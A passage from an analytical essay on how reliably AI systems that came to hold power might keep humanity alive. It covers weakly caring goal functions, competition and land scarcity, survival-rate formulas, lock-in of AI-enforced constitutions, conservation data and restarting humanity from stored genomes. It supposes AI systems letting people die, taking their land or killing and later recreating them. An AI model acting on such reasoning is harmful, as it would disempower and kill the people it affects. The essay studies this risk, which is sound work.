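A system with this goal spends a fraction *w* of its resources on people, however rich it becomes. The logarithms mean that each extra galaxy is worth less to it than the one before, so at some point a little spending on people is worth more than further spending on its own projects. Another possible goal is to maximise

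(1 − *w*)*x* + *wy*.

If *w* is below one half, a system with this goal devotes no resources to people, because every unit contributes more to the goal when used elsewhere. Even if the system had 4 billion galaxies, it would not set aside a billionth of them, or four galaxies, for people.

Greenblatt answers that slight care here means being willing to give up a small share of one's resources, and that people often show this willingness. Few people would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy. This is a fair description of people, but we can't infer from it which kind of goal AI systems will have, and the 85% is largely a guess about that.

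A commenter on Nesov's essay repeats a comparison by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. If AI systems surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth would mean giving up about the same share of the Sun's light as a couple of dollars is of a billionaire's wealth, yet most people can't get a couple of dollars out of a billionaire. The proportion is about right, since the Earth catches roughly one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. One objection in the comments is that billionaires face far more requests than they could ever meet, while humanity as a whole is a single, conspicuous cause. That seems convincing for the species, but less so for any particular person.

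How much AI systems would sacrifice by protecting people also depends on how patient they are. A system that values the far future as much as the present would lose a billionth of everything it hopes to achieve by waiting a month. A system that values each year 5% less than the one before would lose about 0.4%, or about four million times as much. An impatient system might therefore let people die in the initial rush, even if protecting them afterwards would have required almost no sacrifice.

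A third commenter calls the arrangement a "very fragile equilibrium", in which people would die out if AI systems valued them a little less and would get a share of power if AI systems valued them a little more. This seems overstated, because on Greenblatt's figures people could survive on a billionth of the available resources, while a real share of power might take 1%, or ten million times as much. Small changes in how much AI systems care would therefore rarely matter, and the greater danger is that they could stop caring altogether.

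### Reasons other than care

Greenblatt attributes about 40% of the case for a small motive to keep people alive to kindness and 60% to trade. AI systems might keep people alive because someone else would reward them for it, such as aliens they expect to meet or, more speculatively, distant beings whose wishes they can only infer. They might also want to show other AI systems that they treat weaker parties well. Property law could also help. If AI systems relied on ownership rules in dealing with one another, seizing human property would set a bad precedent, and anyone who took it would gain less if people owned less.

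All of these reasons could stop applying.

| Reason to protect people | What could end it |
|---|---|
| Care for people | Newer AI systems don't share it |
| Reward from others | Nobody offers one, or the buyers accept digital copies |
| Reputation | One system becomes so dominant that it no longer needs anyone's trust |
| Property law | Human land becomes worth more than the precedent |

A different reply is that most people have little influence to lose. One vote almost never decides an election, and hardly anyone has a say in which technologies companies develop or when the next recession comes. People still find meaning in their families, friends and hobbies. On this view, it would make little difference to them if AI systems replaced the officials and bankers who make the decisions now, and the AI systems might even govern better.

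This is plausible as a claim about daily life, but it does little to answer the argument from cumulative risk. Powerless people today have human rulers, who share their interest in avoiding extinction. A president can catch the same diseases they can, and officials who track asteroids have families on the same planet. Losing that shared interest could leave a farmer's daily life unchanged while raising the chance that the farmer's descendants die out.

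### Scarce land and competition

Farming takes up more than a third of the Earth's land, so people would be using a large share of the resources AI systems could reach while those systems were still confined to the Earth. The resources in distant galaxies would make that share small only once AI systems could reach them.

David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, described how this might go wrong in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He expects a comfortable and possibly long period first, when goods are cheap and people live in luxury apartments while the machine economy grows. The frightening phase comes once that economy has doubled enough times that land or power is scarce again. By then, an acre that supports a small group of people might instead support millions of digital minds. Governments, or the AI systems behind them, could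 come to see the group as "criminally decadent" for keeping it.

Legal ownership might not protect people. Duvenaud points out that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Still, Duvenaud finds it plausible that people would keep some small rent forever, and admits to having no decisive argument against it.

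Nesov and Duvenaud disagree less than they seem to. Duvenaud is right that the value of what AI systems could do with an acre keeps rising, and Nesov is right that the acre becomes a smaller part of everything they own as they spread into space. If AI systems weigh the value of the land people occupy as a share of their own wealth, the danger to people is greatest before AI systems leave the Earth and then fades. If they weigh it in absolute terms, the danger keeps growing.

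Competition could also leave whoever pays for protection at a disadvantage. Suppose one AI-run company puts all its income into growth and grows by 30% a year, while a second spends 1% of its income on people and grows by 29.7%. After 600 years, which is about as long as the universe's matter could support such growth, the second company would be a quarter of the first's size. If it spent only 0.1% on people, it would be 87% of the first's size, and if it spent a billionth, the difference would be negligible.

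So competition seriously threatens generous protection, but is only a weak threat to protection that costs very little. Checking that each new AI system still cares about people before deploying it might cost more than the protection itself. If developers could solve that problem permanently, the protective company would fall behind once and then keep pace. If they had to pay to solve it again for every new model, the cost would compound like the 1% in the example.

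Even a small disadvantage could be fatal in a fight that only the stronger side survives. It would matter much less if territory were easier to defend than to conquer, because the weaker company could then keep its territory and the people living there.

### When protection ends

Suppose that AI systems do protect people, and perfectly. Let *d* be the chance per year that this protection ends for good. If people die out as soon as it ends, the chance that they last *T* years is

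*S*(*T*) = e^(−*dT*).

This is the formula for a constant hazard rate, with *d* in place of *h*. Any danger that remains under protection lowers the chance of survival further. Protection therefore makes long-term survival depend on the protectors continuing to protect people. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, *d* must be below about 1 in 9.5 million, however good the protection is while it lasts.

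The rate *d* covers every way that protection could end. AI systems might stop caring about people, lose a war to rivals that never cared, or break down. The rates of these failures add up, so making the systems' goals perfectly stable would achieve little if the systems still faced a 1 in 10,000 chance of defeat each year.

People might not die out immediately, of course. If their hazard rate is *u* once they are on their own, they last 1/*d* + 1/*u* years on average, and their chance of lasting *T* years is

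*S*(*T*) = (*u*e^(−*dT*) − *d*e^(−*uT*))/(*u* − *d*).

The next table assumes that protection has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending each year.

| Hazard rate after protection ends | Chance of surviving 100,000 years | Chance of surviving a million years |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate extinction | 37% | 0.0045% |
| 1 in 1,000 per year | 37% | 0.0046% |
| 1 in 10,000 per year | 41% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 870,000 per year | 96% | 36% |

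Surviving for another thousand or ten thousand years after protection ends hardly improves the long-term odds. The odds improve greatly only in the last row, where the hazard rate returns to the lowest upper bound on the natural extinction rate. To return to that rate, people would need land, skills and freedom to move, and whatever replaced their protectors would have to leave them alone.

Protection that uses the fewest resources could leave people dependent on the AI systems. Greenblatt notes that AI systems with only a very small motive to protect people might boil the oceans and keep people in shelters. Those people would be very poorly placed to survive if the systems ever stopped looking after them. If the systems instead left the Earth intact and let people farm it, people would have a second means of survival that didn't depend on the systems' goodwill.

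Temporary lapses in protection are less deadly if another AI system steps in. Suppose that, on average, protection lapses once every thousand years and takes ten years to restore, and that people's extinction risk during a lapse is 1 in 1,000 per year. About 1% of lapses would then cause extinction, for an overall risk of about 1 in 100,000 per year. If restoring protection took only one year, the overall risk would be about 1 in a million per year.

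Having many protectors also helps, since only one needs to care about people. But it helps much less if nobody replaces the ones that stop caring. If each of ten independent AI systems has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of permanently stopping, the last one will stop after about 29,000 years on average. With a hundred systems, the average rises only to about 52,000 years.

### Could protection be permanent?

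Institutions change partly because their leaders die and younger generations disagree with older ones. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that AI could remove these and several other causes of change. Software doesn't age and its makers can copy it exactly, a world government would have no foreign rivals, and eventually there might be no important technologies left to invent. MacAskill suggests that history, though unpredictable now, will eventually settle into a stable state.

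MacAskill draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, in which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how a dominant power could make a set of rules last indefinitely. It would first train an AI system to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. Then it would put that system in charge of the country, or build all its police and military robots to obey the constitution. It would store copies of the system in many places in case one was destroyed. As the working systems learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill likens this check to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means. Rival powers could protect a treaty in the same way if each could inspect the other's AI systems.

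If the constitution included a duty to keep people safe, *d* could be extremely low. Storing the system accurately is the easy part. Suppose it takes up 10 trillion bits, each bit in each copy has a 1 in a million chance of flipping every day, and a program compares nine copies daily and corrects any bit that disagrees with the majority. If the copies fail independently, the chance of even one lasting error in a million years is about 1 in 2 million.

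Keeping an AI system's file intact is easier than making sure it keeps having the same effect. Whatever goals today's models have are spread through the same numbers as their knowledge, so training that adds knowledge can also change the goals. Loading the original system to judge its successors helps only while it can still understand them. After ten thousand years of new science, it might be no better at judging them than Madison would be at checking computer code.

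Even a very reliable process fails if AI systems repeat it often enough. Suppose they design a new generation every ten years, and that each generation has a 99.9% chance of inheriting their care for people. The chance that this care survives a million years is then 0.999 to the power of 100,000, or about 4 in 10^44. For that chance to reach 90%, each generation could have no more than about a 1 in 950,000 chance of failing to inherit it.

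An AI system with almost any goal would have its own reason to make sure its successors share that goal, since they would then help achieve it. Nesov thinks that early advanced systems might hold back the development of more capable ones until they knew how to build them safely. A commenter thinks this is unlikely, because it assumes that AI systems would be as attached to their current values as many people are to theirs.

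MacAskill also describes how a short period of control could grow into a permanent one, which the essay calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years uses them to make itself secure for the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. Whether its control becomes permanent depends on how the risk of failure changes from one period to the next. If the chance of losing control is 1% in each period, the government has about an 84% chance of lasting a million years and a 76% chance of lasting a billion, but no chance of lasting forever, because the number of periods has no limit. If the risk instead starts at 1% and halves each period, the government has about a 98% chance of lasting forever.

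Protection could last in the same way if AI systems kept getting better at it. This is the most hopeful version of the reply, and it is mathematically possible. But MacAskill's argument gives reason to expect that whatever values the most powerful parties hold would persist. If those values include people's safety, *d* may be close to zero. If they don't, people may be permanently unprotected. Lock-in would replace much of the yearly risk with a single early risk, like the one-off chance of dying in a takeover. Suppose protection has a 20% chance of becoming permanent, and humanity otherwise faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year. Humanity's chance of surviving a million years would then be about 20%.

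Locking in a duty to protect people could also lock in its mistakes, such as leaving out something that people turn out to need. If the system could change its rules to correct these mistakes, it could also weaken the rules.

*Weak point in “most important century”*, an essay from a series arguing that this century could shape the very long run, names lock-in as one of the weakest points in the series and calls the main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". No institution has lasted long enough to show that a yearly failure rate below 1 in 9.5 million is possible.

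### How people protect endangered species

Conservation is the closest real example of a powerful species looking after weaker ones. For *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?* (2021), Bolam, Mair and colleagues asked 28 evaluators for birds and 26 for mammals to judge which species would have disappeared from the wild without help. The evaluators made separate estimates, discussed each species together and could then revise their estimates. They concluded that conservation prevented between 28 and 48 extinctions from 1993 to 2020, while 15 species died out or probably did.

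Extinction rates would therefore have been 2.9 to 4.2 times higher without conservation. This is an impressive achievement, and according to *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions*, the estimate is almost certainly too low because Bolam and colleagues counted only clear cases. But by this estimate, conservation prevented only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the extinctions that would otherwise have occurred. If AI systems cut a human extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 per year by a factor of 4.2, humanity's chance of surviving a million years would still be only about 1 in 22 billion.

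Hands-on help works much better than legal protection alone. *Inevitable fates?* (Smith, Ewen and colleagues, 2026) followed 141 bird and mammal species that had been below 50 wild individuals at some point since 1950. Some received hands-on help, such as captive breeding or removing predators.

| Outcome | Direct help (51 species) | No direct help (90 species) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered to at least 100 individuals | 61% | 2% |
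| Still below 100 | 27% | 61% |
| Extinct | 12% | 37% |

Laws, protected areas and public campaigns had no clear association with recovery on their own. Conservationists may have picked the easier cases, so the table could exaggerate how much their help achieved. It is still good evidence that a tiny population can recover. The Mauritius kestrel was down to four wild birds in 1974 and numbered at least 350 by the late 1990s.

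The record is less encouraging about the long term. Six of the 51 species that received direct help died out within at most 75 years, which implies an average extinction rate of at least 1 in 640 per year. At that rate, a species would have at most about a 21% chance of lasting a thousand years. These were some of the rarest animals in the world, so the rate is weak evidence about a population of billions, but a 90% chance of lasting a million years would require a rate about 15,000 times lower.

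Smith and colleagues report that many recovered species remain under intensive management, although some, such as the Rodrigues warbler, now need little. The Mauritius kestrel population had fallen back below 250 by 2021. The Lord Howe woodhen, an Australian island bird, shows why it is better to remove a threat than to manage it. Conservationists rescued the species when about 23 birds were left, and the population then stayed at around 200 for decades. They cleared the island of rodents in 2019, and by 2024 there were 1,638 woodhens.

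Some species die out even though people want to save them. Conservationists knew for more than a decade that the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a small bat, was at risk, but indecision and delay kept them from acting in time. Other species decline because the civilisation that protects them also destroys their habitat. *Measuring trends in extinction risk* reports that when land vertebrates genuinely moved from one risk category to another between 1980 and 2008, only 68 of the 928 changes were improvements, and conservation brought about all but four of those.

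Leaving animals alone may not be enough to prevent their extinction. In *Threat reduction must be coupled with targeted recovery programmes*, Stewart, Venditti and colleagues (2025) modelled about 10,000 bird species and found that ending every threat across at least half of each species' range would prevent only half of the projected extinctions.

In some ways, protecting people would be easier for AI systems than protecting species is for conservationists. Conservationists work with small budgets and limited knowledge, and Nesov argues that species die out mainly when saving them is expensive or difficult, which it wouldn't be for a superintelligent system. People also number in the billions and, unlike kestrels, can say what they need.

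In other ways the comparison is too optimistic. People evolved alongside other animals, depend on many of them and often find them beautiful. AI systems might have none of these reasons to value people. Modern conservation is also less than a century old, which is too short a record to show whether a powerful species would keep protecting weaker ones for ten thousand years.

### Recreating people from stored data

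A reply in the discussion of Nesov's essay suggests that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and restart humanity later, when it was more convenient. This may take even fewer resources than shelters. The superintelligence would create new people from genetic data, raise them at first in a society of AI systems pretending to be human, and use internet archives to restore the culture.

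One human genome fits in about 750 megabytes, so an ordinary hard drive could hold the genomes of 1,000 people, the top of Rodriguez's range for a population with enough genetic diversity. AI systems that cared only slightly about humanity might therefore see a genetic archive as a good enough substitute for protecting living people.

Whether this counts as survival depends on what is supposed to survive. If extinction means that no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain, humanity would be extinct from the death of the last person until the birth of the first new one. The extinction would be temporary, but everyone who was alive before it would still be dead. The reply accepts that the plan "kills the presently living humans, but preserves the future of humanity". Nesov uses "the future of humanity" to include minds that descend from our civilisation but are not biologically human.

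Greenblatt counts digitally copying a living person as death if they didn't consent and would object on reflection, but not if they agreed to it. If nobody ever runs the copy, it counts as death either way. Under the stricter definition, a world with only digital people would have no living humans, however happy the digital people were.

Conservation offers the strongest comparison in favour of archives. Seven of the species that Smith and colleagues studied once had no individuals left in the wild and later returned from captivity, including the European bison, which now numbers over 6,000. But those species always had living members, and most of their young were raised by their parents or by keepers who had watched the parents. People restored from an archive would have no human parents, and anything the records left out would be lost.

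An archive could still reduce the risk of permanent extinction. If people have a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying out each year and AI systems bring them back 99% of the time, the risk of permanent extinction is 1 in a million per year. Humanity would then have a 37% chance of avoiding permanent extinction for a million years. Bringing people back 99.9% of the time would raise that to 90%. These figures count every return as a success, however many generations died in between.

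The archive would need protection too, and AI systems would have to keep intending to restore people from it. People in a shelter need food every day, so neglecting them has immediate consequences that other AI systems might notice. AI systems could easily put off restoring people from an archive for another thousand years, because the delay would have no immediate consequences and nobody would be alive to object.
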